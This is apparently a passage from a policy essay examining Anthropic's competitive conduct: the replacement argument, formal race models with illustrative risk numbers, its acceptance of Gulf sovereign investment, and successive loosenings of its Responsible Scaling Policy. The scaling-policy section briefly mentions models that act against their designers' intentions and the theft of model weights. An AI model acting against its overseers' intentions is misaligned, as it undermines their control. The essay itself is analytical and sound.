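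The four items that Amodei calls ordinary business do little to show which of the two readings is right. A laboratory needs chips and computing power to stay at the frontier, whatever its reasons for being there. He adds that the four items predate his September call for the industry to slow down. This deals with the complaint that he broke his own advice, but the racing charge is largely about what Anthropic was doing before he gave it. The spending on faster AI research is the most awkward of the four, because it hastens the recursive self-improvement that he wants the law to limit. He could reply that he wants a limit on everybody, and that if Anthropic held back before one exists, it would be restraining only itself.

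The items Amodei half concedes are more telling, because the letter, the comment and the bill all erred in Anthropic's favor. Amodei seems to think, on Mowshowitz's reading, that a well-run company should expect some errors. That is reasonable, and if honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt the company, three would all help it one time in eight. This is only a mild coincidence, and Calvin was looking for mistakes of this kind. Anthropic also makes errors that hurt it. Its bioweapons filters block so much harmless work that, according to Amodei, biologists joke about them and competitors use them in sales pitches.

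### "You can't do safety from second place"

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). It commits each company to internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and a board committee. After the signing, Amodei told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", an idea he credited to the president, and that "we can win safe" (NDTV Profit, *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'*, 2026). In early October, Mowshowitz made the opposite claim in the table of contents of *AI #189*: "You can do safety from second place."

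Given the occasion, the comment can be read charitably as an attempt to promote safety to people who mainly wanted to hear about victory. Mowshowitz observes that President Trump panics when he hears talk of slowing down, and that one can take basic precautions and present them as part of winning.

Rivals could also hear the claim that safety is impossible from second place, however, and only one company can be first. If two laboratories both believe it, each has to try to overtake the other for safety's sake, and neither can ever ease off. OpenAI made the opposite assumption in 2018 when it promised to step aside for a careful rival. Amodei's concession doesn't make clear whether he regrets the claim or only how he made it, though his November footnote suggests that he doesn't believe it as stated.

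## Whether one laboratory's restraint lowers the total risk

Anthropic's defenders and critics both rely on a guess about what would happen if the company held back. Defenders expect a less careful developer to fill the gap, while critics expect the industry to slow down a little, or at least to have one fewer dangerous project. A laboratory that guesses wrong makes the world more dangerous, even if its concern for safety is sincere.

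### "If we don't, someone worse will"

The replacement argument is that refusing to do something harmful achieves nothing if someone else will do it anyway, and makes things worse if they are less careful. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it loosened its scaling policy in 2026.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover points out that this could excuse almost anything, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer. Most people wouldn't take the excuse seriously from a killer, yet it is hard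 to refute if you judge acts by their consequences.

Glover does judge acts that way, so he asks whether refusing really makes no difference. The scientist might find more useful research to do. If he takes the job, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons work, and he will look like a hypocrite if he campaigns against it. Glover calls effects of this kind spirals when they feed on themselves, as when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer buy it. He concedes that an obscure scientist with a family to support might still be right to take the job, but a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. Anthropic is much closer to Russell, because it has only a few rivals and they watch it closely. Its influence strengthens the case for refusing, but also the case for taking part, since Amodei's race to the top is an attempt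 to start a good spiral from inside the industry.

A common reply to the replacement argument is to ask what would happen if everyone reasoned that way. Glover doesn't think this reply works. A country in a military standoff might disarm because it thinks every country should, and be destroyed because the others didn't. Anyone who says that Anthropic should stop because all the laboratories should stop has the same problem, unless they can show that the others would follow.

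Some people would refuse to take part whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. He thinks it puts too much weight on keeping one's hands clean when other people suffer as a result. Mowshowitz's ethical objection to building dangerous AI is close to this principle.

Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on Glover's paper, adds the worry that if the excuse became popular, people would rationalise terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it makes no difference. Companies with billions of dollars at stake seem especially likely to do this.

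### When staying in the race lowers the risk

Suppose that everyone else's systems would carry a total risk R if a laboratory left the race. If it stays, three things change:

- It removes an amount b from the risk of its rivals' systems, by setting an example or by keeping customers and staff away from a less careful developer.
- Its own systems add a risk r.
- It makes its rivals hurry, which adds a.

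The total is then R − b + r + a. This is lower than R only if **b > r + a**.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The other developers' systems would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe without the laboratory. By staying it removes 5 percentage points from that (b) and adds 2 points of its own (r). The verdict then depends on how much it speeds up its rivals:

| a, in percentage points | Total risk if it leaves | Total risk if it stays | Effect of staying |
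|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | Lowers the risk |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | None |
| 4 | 20% | 21% | Raises the risk |

(Simple addition is only a good approximation when the risks are small. With large ones, you have to multiply the chances of surviving each.)

The laboratory is equally careful in all three rows, but an observer can't tell whether it should exist without knowing whether a is 1 or 4.

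Replacement is part of b. Suppose that if the laboratory left, another company would build the same systems and they would be equally dangerous. Leaving would remove 2 points of risk and add 2 elsewhere, so r would cancel out. The other 3 points of b would be the laboratory's good influence, and staying would be right only if a was less than 3. So even perfect replacement doesn't settle whether the laboratory should stay. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, claims that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier "while the world is no safer". That is true only if b is at least r plus a, which is a much stronger claim than that rivals would carry on.

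Each compromise needs its own test. In the row where a is 1, the total is 18%. If releasing a model early preserves some influence, which raises b by 0.2, but also raises r by 0.1 and a by 0.3, the total rises to 18.2%. The world is still better off with this laboratory than without it, but the laboratory should not have released the model early. So Amodei's general defence of being at the frontier can't justify each thing the company does to stay there.

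### Two kinds of rival

What restraint achieves also depends on what the rivals want. Karnofsky doesn't think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and expects some of them simply to take any ground that Anthropic gave up. The two kinds of rival would rank the possible outcomes like this:

| Rank | Rival in a prisoner's dilemma | Rival that takes the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Best | It races alone | It races alone |
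| Second | Both hold back | Both race |
| Third | Both race | Both hold back |
| Worst | It holds back alone | It holds back alone |

Both kinds of rival would continue developing AI if the laboratory stopped alone, but they would respond differently to an agreement to stop. The rival in the prisoner's dilemma would sign if it could trust the other side to comply. The rival that takes the laboratory's place would refuse, perhaps because it thinks the danger is small or hopes to overtake, and only a law or a change in what it expects to gain would stop it.

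A laboratory that doesn't know which kind of situation it faces can offer to stop if the others do. It loses little if they refuse, and in a prisoner's dilemma the offer may work. Amodei's proposal for common limits on the pace of development is roughly such an offer. What to do if the offer fails is less clear. Even *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for cooperation, leaves open whether to race against an opponent who is certain to race.

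A rival might also prefer to hold back as long as the other side does too, a possibility the two columns leave out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, the firms restrain themselves out of self-interest. In between, both outcomes are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries instead of firms, and the case for pausing again depends on the payoffs, such as the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from uncontrolled AI.

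In Fudenberg and Koh's restrained outcome, the firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The leader may pause to wait for it, and both can pause once they are level. This complicates Karnofsky's argument, because a follower that intends to stop after catching up looks the same, while it is racing, as one that doesn't. But the model assumes that firms know how dangerous the frontier is, whereas companies in Karnofsky's grey zone don't, and those that believe the danger is low will race.

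### What the race models imply

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can finish sooner by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a disaster more likely. The effect of adding teams counts against a laboratory staying in the race, since leaving would reduce their number.

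Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger rises when teams know more about one another. Fudenberg and Koh find nearly the opposite, that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities for a while. The results probably differ because each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model decides only once, so learning that a rival is close mainly gives it a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so a firm that abandons restraint gains less if its rival notices quickly.

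*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of what one laboratory's restraint achieves. Li Gan, an economist, models three identical laboratories that each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Gan takes these figures from an illustrative scenario and doesn't offer them as forecasts.

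If one laboratory almost stops, cutting its research share to 0.06%, the other two also slow down, from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a rule held all three laboratories to 0.06%, the chance would fall to 6%. One laboratory's restraint therefore achieves only 27% of the reduction that the common rule would, but by this estimate it still makes the world clearly safer.

Gan's assumptions leave out most of what a defender would put into b. The laboratories are identical, so none is more careful than the others or improves the others' practices. Each also has its own computing power, which no other laboratory takes over if it slows down. The model does measure the other side of the inequality. By Gan's formula for combining the laboratories' risks, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had continued at full speed. So about 14 of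 the 18 points come from the laboratory's own systems, and about 4 from its rivals slowing down.

Rivals could also speed up when one laboratory slows down. In Gan's three-laboratory model, they respond to a small cut by slowing down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each laboratory is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up, so *a* can be negative and a laboratory's presence can slow its rivals.

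Gan's results also suggest discounting b. When safety research becomes 25% more productive for everyone, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept to their old speed. But they race faster in response, so it falls only to 66%. Across several such cases, the faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. If Anthropic's safety techniques spread to its rivals, some of the benefit may be lost in the same way.

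Too much restraint can raise the total risk if a rival can't be influenced. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper, considers a case in which the laboratories of a leading country slow down together while a follower country doesn't. The total risk is lowest, at 57%, when the leader's laboratories spend 2.5% of their computing power on capability research, and more than half of that risk comes from the follower. If they cut that share to 0.85%, the lowest at which they keep their lead, the total risk rises to 72%. This supports the defenders of such compromises, but the result concerns countries, and a laboratory in San Francisco can't assume that a competitor in the same city is equally hard to influence.

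A laboratory's belief that it is safer than its rivals can also drive the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which an actor that is safer than its rival has an extra reason to race. If two laboratories each think they are the safer one, both have that reason, even though at least one of them is wrong.

### How much influence Anthropic has had

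The best evidence for b is the spread of safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months of Anthropic's first RSP in 2023. By March 2026 eleven other companies had similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI. They say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and that the frameworks became a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Laws matter more than voluntary imitation because they also bind companies that don't care about Anthropic's example.

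Still, the count is evidence that an idea spread, but it doesn't measure how much risk the idea removed, since a framework can seriously constrain a company or change nothing. Some companies might have written one without Anthropic, especially once regulators became interested. METR, which builds no frontier models, had helped develop the idea. Anthropic deserves credit for going first, but b should include only the influence it would lose by leaving the frontier. That excludes laws already passed, which would remain in force if Anthropic stopped.

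Influence can also spread bad practice. Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the collective-action problem is real, and came to think fairly well of version 3.0, but they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting Anthropic's added transparency measures. If the original RSP counts towards b because others copied it, any loosening they copy has to count against b.

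### How much it speeds up the others

There is less evidence on how much a leading laboratory accelerates the field. Amodei admits that being ahead has this effect, but doesn't estimate its size. *Against racing to AGI* explains that racing is dangerous because safety researchers get less time with systems at each level of capability, and because competition draws people and computing power away from safety work.

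*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Participants also took account of their opponent's last move. The response to opponents fits Amodei's view that conduct spreads between laboratories. The effect of being behind casts doubt on his preference for leading, because a laboratory that pulls ahead puts its rivals in the position where participants took more risks. A game is weak evidence about companies with boards, lawyers and investors, though the experiment did measure how people react to a competitor's lead.

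It is hard to show that a rival trained or released a model sooner because of Anthropic, since companies rarely explain their schedules frankly. The benefits are easier to see, because anyone can count published frameworks. A laboratory that adds up what it can document will therefore tend to overstate its benefits relative to how much it speeds up rivals, even if it doesn't mean to.

### Between full speed and stopping

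Laboratories usually have options between racing and closing down. They can delay a release, as Anthropic did with the first Claude in 2022, or offer a model to fewer customers. They can refuse particular uses, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, though a rival may then supply a model for those uses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies further measures that regulators could impose, which a laboratory could also adopt by itself. The laboratory could slow down whenever the estimated monthly risk reached a ceiling, or use only older models for its own AI research. It could also move computing power from customers to safety research while leaving capability research unchanged.

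A laboratory that partly restrains itself may fall behind less than one would expect. In Gan's model, a laboratory that halves its research share from 50% to 25% finishes in about 22 months instead of 18, because its growing computing power makes up for part of the cut. If its rivals don't change speed, its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33% to about 27%. Cutting the share to 10% delays the laboratory by around ten months and lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68%.

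Devoting more computing power to safety also lowers the risk, at least if every laboratory does it. When all three laboratories raise the share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, even though they also race faster.

The estimate that slowing down causes a modest delay of four months depends on an assumption that a laboratory under commercial pressure would dispute. In Gan's model, laboratories gain computing power at the same rate however slowly they go, and revenue doesn't affect their decisions. A real laboratory has to pay for its chips, and if customers and investors leave when it slows down, the delay could be much longer.

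## Taking investment from Gulf states

To keep up with its competitors, a laboratory has to raise money for chips, and Gulf governments hold some of the largest sums available. Anthropic's dealings with those governments began with a refusal, before Amodei's memo of July 2025.

### The Saudi refusal and the Abu Dhabi purchase

In early 2024 FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, was selling its roughly 8% stake in Anthropic to repay its customers. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, and its executives cited national security, according to unnamed sources in a CNBC report that The Block relayed.

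FTX sold two-thirds of the stake that March for $880 million. ATIC Third International Investment Company, which the government of Abu Dhabi owns, was the largest of about two dozen buyers. It paid $500 million, about five times as much as the next-largest buyer, according to Data Center Dynamics. That bought nearly 3% of Anthropic, based on the company's $18 billion valuation in its late 2023 funding round (Singh, *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*).

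So a Gulf government was already a substantial shareholder sixteen months before the memo. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) says the company first ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, then backtracked. That overstates the original refusal, which according to CNBC concerned Saudi Arabia. None of Abu Dhabi's $500 million reached Anthropic in 2024, because FTX was the seller, but in 2025 the company sought Gulf money for its own use.

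Amodei argued publicly that democracies should keep control of the most powerful AI. Anthropic defended strict limits on chip exports and opposed large data centres in the Middle East. When President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined him to meet the Saudi crown prince. Anthropic's leaders were "notably absent", according to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*.

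### The memo's argument

Two months later, Amodei sent the memo to staff on Slack, and WIRED obtained it. He wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital to invest, and that access to it would be a very large benefit to a company trying to stay at the frontier. Anthropic's previous funding round, early that year, had raised $3.5 billion.

He then distinguished between taking money and building data centres. He had opposed large training clusters in the region because he expected AI to be the most powerful technology in the world, and thought that authoritarian governments with a hold on its supply chain could gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. A "purely financial" investment would give them no such hold. The distinction is reasonable, because a government can seize a data centre on its own territory but can't seize an American company by owning 2% of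 the shares.

Amodei also admitted that an investor who might fund the next round has some "soft power", because the company will find it harder to refuse the investor's requests. He worried that the largest sums might not be available unless Anthropic agreed to some things it opposed. He proposed to "see how much we can get without agreeing to these things", which he guessed was still many billions, and to hold firm if the investors asked for more in return.

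This is the weakest step in the memo, because Amodei was predicting that Anthropic would resist future pressure while explaining why it was already giving way. The plan, as WIRED reports it, also doesn't cap the share of the company that Gulf investors may own or the share of a funding round they may supply. A cap would have made pressure easier to resist, since an investor who provides 3% of a round is much easier to disappoint than one who provides 30%.

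Amodei blamed the company's position on the failure to secure a rule for all AI companies. Anthropic had "vociferously pushed" for a ban on big data centres in the Middle East because, without an authority to block them, companies would gain by getting ever closer to the region's governments. He described the typical view at other companies as "outsourcing our largest 5 GW training runs to UAE/Saudi is fine". (Five gigawatts is about the output of five large nuclear reactors.) He wrote that this left Anthropic at a significant disadvantage, and that it had to make up for some of it in a less objectionable way.

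If this account is accurate, Anthropic had asked for a rule that would have bound it too, as a company constrained by competition should.

The memo's answer to the moral objection is weaker. Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He is right, since any large company will make some bad people richer. But a less strict principle is enough to object to Gulf investment, namely that a company shouldn't make the rulers of a dictatorship billions of dollars richer when it could get the money from someone else. The objection then depends on whether other investors would provide the money.

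### Favouring a ban on X and then doing X

Amodei expected people to call the decision hypocritical. He argued that it is consistent for a company to ask for a rule that nobody may do X and then, "if that policy fails and everyone else does X, to reluctantly do x ourselves."

He is right that someone can consistently favour a ban on X and still do X if the ban fails. Favouring the ban reflects a view about what everyone should do, but the decision after it fails has to take other people's conduct as given. A politician who wants to outlaw large donations is not a hypocrite merely for accepting them while her opponents do.

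But very bad decisions can pass the same test. A builder might campaign for tougher enforcement of the bribery laws, lose, see his competitors bribing officials and start paying bribes himself. He would be as consistent as the politician, but he still shouldn't pay the bribes. Amodei's argument rebuts the charge of hypocrisy but doesn't show that X is justified.

Whether competition justifies taking Gulf investment depends on why such investment would be worth banning. Large political donations do much of their harm by giving one side an advantage, so a candidate who refuses them alone may only help her opponent win. A bribe does harm by corrupting the official who takes it, even if many others are already corrupt. Gulf investment resembles both. If the other laboratories take it, Anthropic falls behind by abstaining, as Amodei said. But each new investment also further enriches the same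 rulers and gives them some influence over another company. Semafor noted in June 2026 that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, owned stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Had Anthropic refused, at least one of the three would have been free of that influence, which is arguably more valuable when the other two are not.

The argument also fits Anthropic's situation less well than it seems to, because the company had campaigned against data centres and was now proposing to take money. Its rivals' plans for data centres may explain why it was at a disadvantage, but they don't show that Gulf investment was an acceptable way to catch up. Amodei needs the separate claim that passive investment does much less harm. I think the memo depends mostly on that claim, and the charge of hypocrisy is something of a distraction.

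The failed campaign doesn't explain the change since 2024 either. When Anthropic turned down Saudi money, it was deciding about its own conduct, and its reported reason was national security. Other companies building data centres doesn't remove that reason. Anthropic could answer that it never reversed the decision. WIRED noted that the company hadn't said whether its stance on Saudi Arabia had changed, and the Gulf investors in its later rounds came from Qatar and the UAE. HUMAIN, a Saudi-backed company, invested in xAI instead.

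### What the Gulf funds bought

Less than two months after the memo, Anthropic closed its $13 billion Series F round. Anthropic (2025) named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, among the significant investors. Maceda's *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise* reports that QIA confirmed the investment but didn't disclose the amount. QIA also joined the next two rounds, according to Darasha's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

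MGX took a more prominent part, co-leading Anthropic's $30 billion Series G in February 2026. Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI conglomerate G42 launched the firm in 2024, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's first board meeting of 2026* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM, calls the Series G investment a "follow-on", so MGX must have owned shares already. MGX invested again in May, and bought more when Anthropic listed its shares in November.

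| Date | Event | Total raised | Valuation | Gulf investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Sale of FTX's shares | $880 million, paid to FTX | About $18 billion | ATIC ($500 million) |
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX as co-lead, QIA |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, QIA |
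| November 2026 | Flotation and private placement | $107.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion | MGX |

Only the 2024 purchase has a known price. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's prospectus names only two large shareholders, Amazon with about 14.7% and Google's parent Alphabet with about 13.7%, and omits investors with less than 5% unless they were selling shares. Each Gulf fund therefore probably owns less than 5%.

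MGX told Bloomberg that its stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the end of the first day's trading, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Amodei had conceded that the investment would enrich dictators, and this figure gives a sense of the scale. It excludes any gain Qatar has made.

The gain also allows a rough estimate of what MGX paid. Adjusted for the new shares Anthropic had issued, its stock closed that day at about four times its price in the February round. If MGX bought its whole stake in February, a $20 billion gain would mean it spent nearly $7 billion. Earlier purchases would lower the estimate and later ones would raise it.

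### Whether Anthropic needed the money

Anthropic needed outside capital in 2025. Its operating loss that year was $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and the $3.5 billion round from early in the year would have covered less than half of the loss.

It is much less clear that the capital had to come from the Gulf. QIA was one of 22 investors named in Anthropic's Series F announcement. An even split would have been about $590 million each. Rounds are rarely split evenly, but it would still be surprising if this one had depended on Qatar. Access to Gulf money may still have helped Anthropic negotiate with other investors, since a company with more potential investors can ask for a better price.

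The argument that Gulf money was necessary is weaker in 2026. By Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the company's filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. Gulf funds probably supplied less than a fifth of the three private rounds since the memo, or less than about $22 billion. Even without $22 billion, Anthropic would still have had more than $100 billion in the bank.

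A defender can say the cash was there to support future spending. Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six computing suppliers over a decade, much of which it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, and Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Suppliers are more willing to sign such contracts with a company that has plenty of money. But $22 billion is at most about 4% of those commitments, and other backers were offering more. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google had committed up to $40 billion.

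When Anthropic went public, demand for its shares was higher than it had planned for. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the shares sold at $83 each, above the target range of $70 to $78, and that the offering grew by about 19%. The offering came to $81.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) says Anthropic kept about $117 billion after fees, which is consistent with the announced share numbers if the underwriters used their option to buy 147 million more shares.

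It would be unfair to judge the memo by this later success, but Anthropic knew much more about its prospects when it accepted Gulf money again in February and May 2026. If it had taken the money only because it had to, the Gulf funds' role would probably have shrunk as other investors sought to invest. Instead, MGX, which was not on the published list of Series F investors, co-led the next round.

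This is evidence for the racing charge, but it isn't overwhelming. Anthropic's spending plans grew along with its bank balance, and selling more shares to a Gulf fund that already owns some does less additional harm than first letting it invest. Turning away an existing shareholder might also have caused offence. These reasons explain why refusing would be awkward, but the memo's justification was the need to stay at the frontier.

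### Whether the limits have held

Anthropic has kept formal control away from its Gulf investors. Its founders jointly direct a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The shares on public sale carry one vote each, so MGX gets votes with any it buys, but no outside investor can outvote the founders on those matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board.

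This structure does little to limit soft power, which an investor can have without votes if the company hopes for more of its money. MGX has returned for every major funding round since February 2026, much as Amodei predicted an investor might. Its chairman is also responsible for his country's national security, so it is hard to be sure its interest is purely financial.

There are some signs that MGX is investing for profit. It also invests in Anthropic's competitors, which would give it a share of the industry's profits whichever company won. In October 2026 its board discussed selling some of its holdings to return money to its own investors, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026). Anthropic's flotation should also weaken MGX's influence, because Anthropic can now raise money from the public and has less reason to please any one fund.

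Outsiders can't tell whether Gulf investors have influenced Anthropic. Perhaps none has asked for anything, or one asked and Anthropic refused. The company may also have become a little quieter on some subject without anyone asking. Anthropic could answer part of this question by publishing the terms of the investments, including any rights to information or to take part in later rounds.

The limit on data centres is easier to check in principle. Anthropic's largest published computing contracts are with Google (about $114.5 billion), Amazon (at least $110 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion), all American companies. The reports of its Gulf funding don't mention an Anthropic training cluster in the region. Both facts fit the promise, but a contract with an American supplier doesn't show where every machine will be.

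Keeping data centers in the United States also addresses only part of what worried Amodei. After the memo leaked, an Anthropic spokesperson told WIRED that the supply chain for frontier models should be on American soil. MGX and its partners have since bought Aligned Data Centers, a major provider of AI infrastructure, in a deal valued at $40 billion (Combs, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*). A laboratory that rented space from such a company in the United States would satisfy the spokesperson's rule, but a firm with close ties to a foreign government would own part of its supply chain. An American site is still much safer than one in Abu Dhabi, because American courts and regulators have power over it.

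### OpenAI's deals in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI has taken Gulf money and planned a data centre in the region. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project with MGX among its financial backers, and four months later, plans for a data centre in Abu Dhabi. MGX also invested in OpenAI that year, at a $300 billion valuation. In March 2026 it co-led the company's $122 billion round, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*.

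OpenAI presented the Abu Dhabi project as good in itself, saying it was helping foreign governments to "build sovereign AI capability in coordination with the US". This position doesn't look hypocritical, because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, hadn't campaigned against such projects. But it also gives OpenAI no reason to stop if its rivals do. Anthropic's defence at least implies that a general ban would end the practice, and that Anthropic should still want one.

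The comparison supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic chose a less objectionable course. If OpenAI trains models in Abu Dhabi or stores them there, it will depend on the local government's goodwill in a way that a company with a few Emirati shareholders doesn't. But the comparison also casts doubt on how much Anthropic lost by refusing to build in the Gulf. Amodei thought in 2025 that rivals' willingness to build there put Anthropic at a significant disadvantage. By May 2026 investors valued Anthropic more highly than any of its rivals, as Semafor noted, and in November it became the first of the major laboratories to list its own shares. Gulf investment may have helped a little, but refusing to build there evidently didn't prevent Anthropic from remaining a leading laboratory.

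OpenAI has also cited its need for capital to defend changes to its corporate form. It began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. In 2025 it replaced that arm with a public benefit corporation without the cap, again citing the amount it had to raise. The nonprofit kept formal control after objections to an earlier plan.

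The need was real in both years, but it doesn't show how much a laboratory has to concede to investors. Anthropic sold more than $100 billion of shares in November 2026 while telling buyers that its founders and trustees would stay in charge. A company with this much demand for its shares can set conditions, including whose money it takes.

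## How Anthropic's scaling policy was loosened

Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy several times before it gave competition as the reason. It had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026. These changes are better documented than the Gulf investment because Anthropic publishes each version and keeps a log of its changes, while much of what outsiders know about the investment comes from a leaked memo and unnamed sources.

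### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) introduced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023 to manage catastrophic risks, whether from people who misuse a model or from a model that acts against its designers' intentions. Its commitments mainly concerned future, more powerful versions of Claude and did not change how people used the current one. The policy was therefore a fairly small burden on Anthropic at first, and would become a large one only as the models improved.

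On the second page of its scaling policy, Anthropic committed in bold to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build them before it could meet the safety requirements (reprinted by Mowshowitz in thezvi). For an ASL-3 model, the requirements included security good enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and that states could steal them only at significant expense. World-class experts also had to try and fail to get the model to help with a catastrophic attack.

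Anthropic's scaling policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency". Its example, according to Williams and Freund, was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. A respectable competitor with somewhat weaker safeguards would probably not have qualified. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policy with government guidance, noted that the emergency exception was the only case in which Anthropic mentioned communicating with governments.

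### The wider exception in version 2

When Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024, it retained the promise to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The policy's opening lines call this a "public commitment".

But clause 7.1.7 made the exception much wider by no longer requiring that the rival be a bad actor or that a catastrophe be imminent. If another frontier developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

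Anthropic's log of the "most notable changes" in version 2.0 has eleven entries, including one on how often to test models, but none on this exception, which was the change that mattered most for the pause.

Version 2 was stricter in another respect, because Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold. If it couldn't, it promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which meant applying stronger safeguards.

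### Changes that had little to do with rivals

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found a few small lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests hadn't used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and in one field the tests weren't designed to show the required sixfold margin between a model and the threshold. Version 2.0 doubled the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic plausibly judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk and that rushed tests were worse than less frequent ones, but it often changed the rules that its practice had fallen short of.

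Version 2.1 of the policy, dated 31 March 2025, ended Anthropic's commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built a model at the level below. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had cited this commitment to answer critics who said that nothing in the policy would stop Anthropic beyond ASL-3. Anthropic dropped it because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The update also added definitions of dangerous capabilities in AI research and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but left the details of the matching safeguards for later. Anthropic began to apply ASL-3 in May.

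Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The update narrowed the security standard the model had to meet. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone working under a state's influence.

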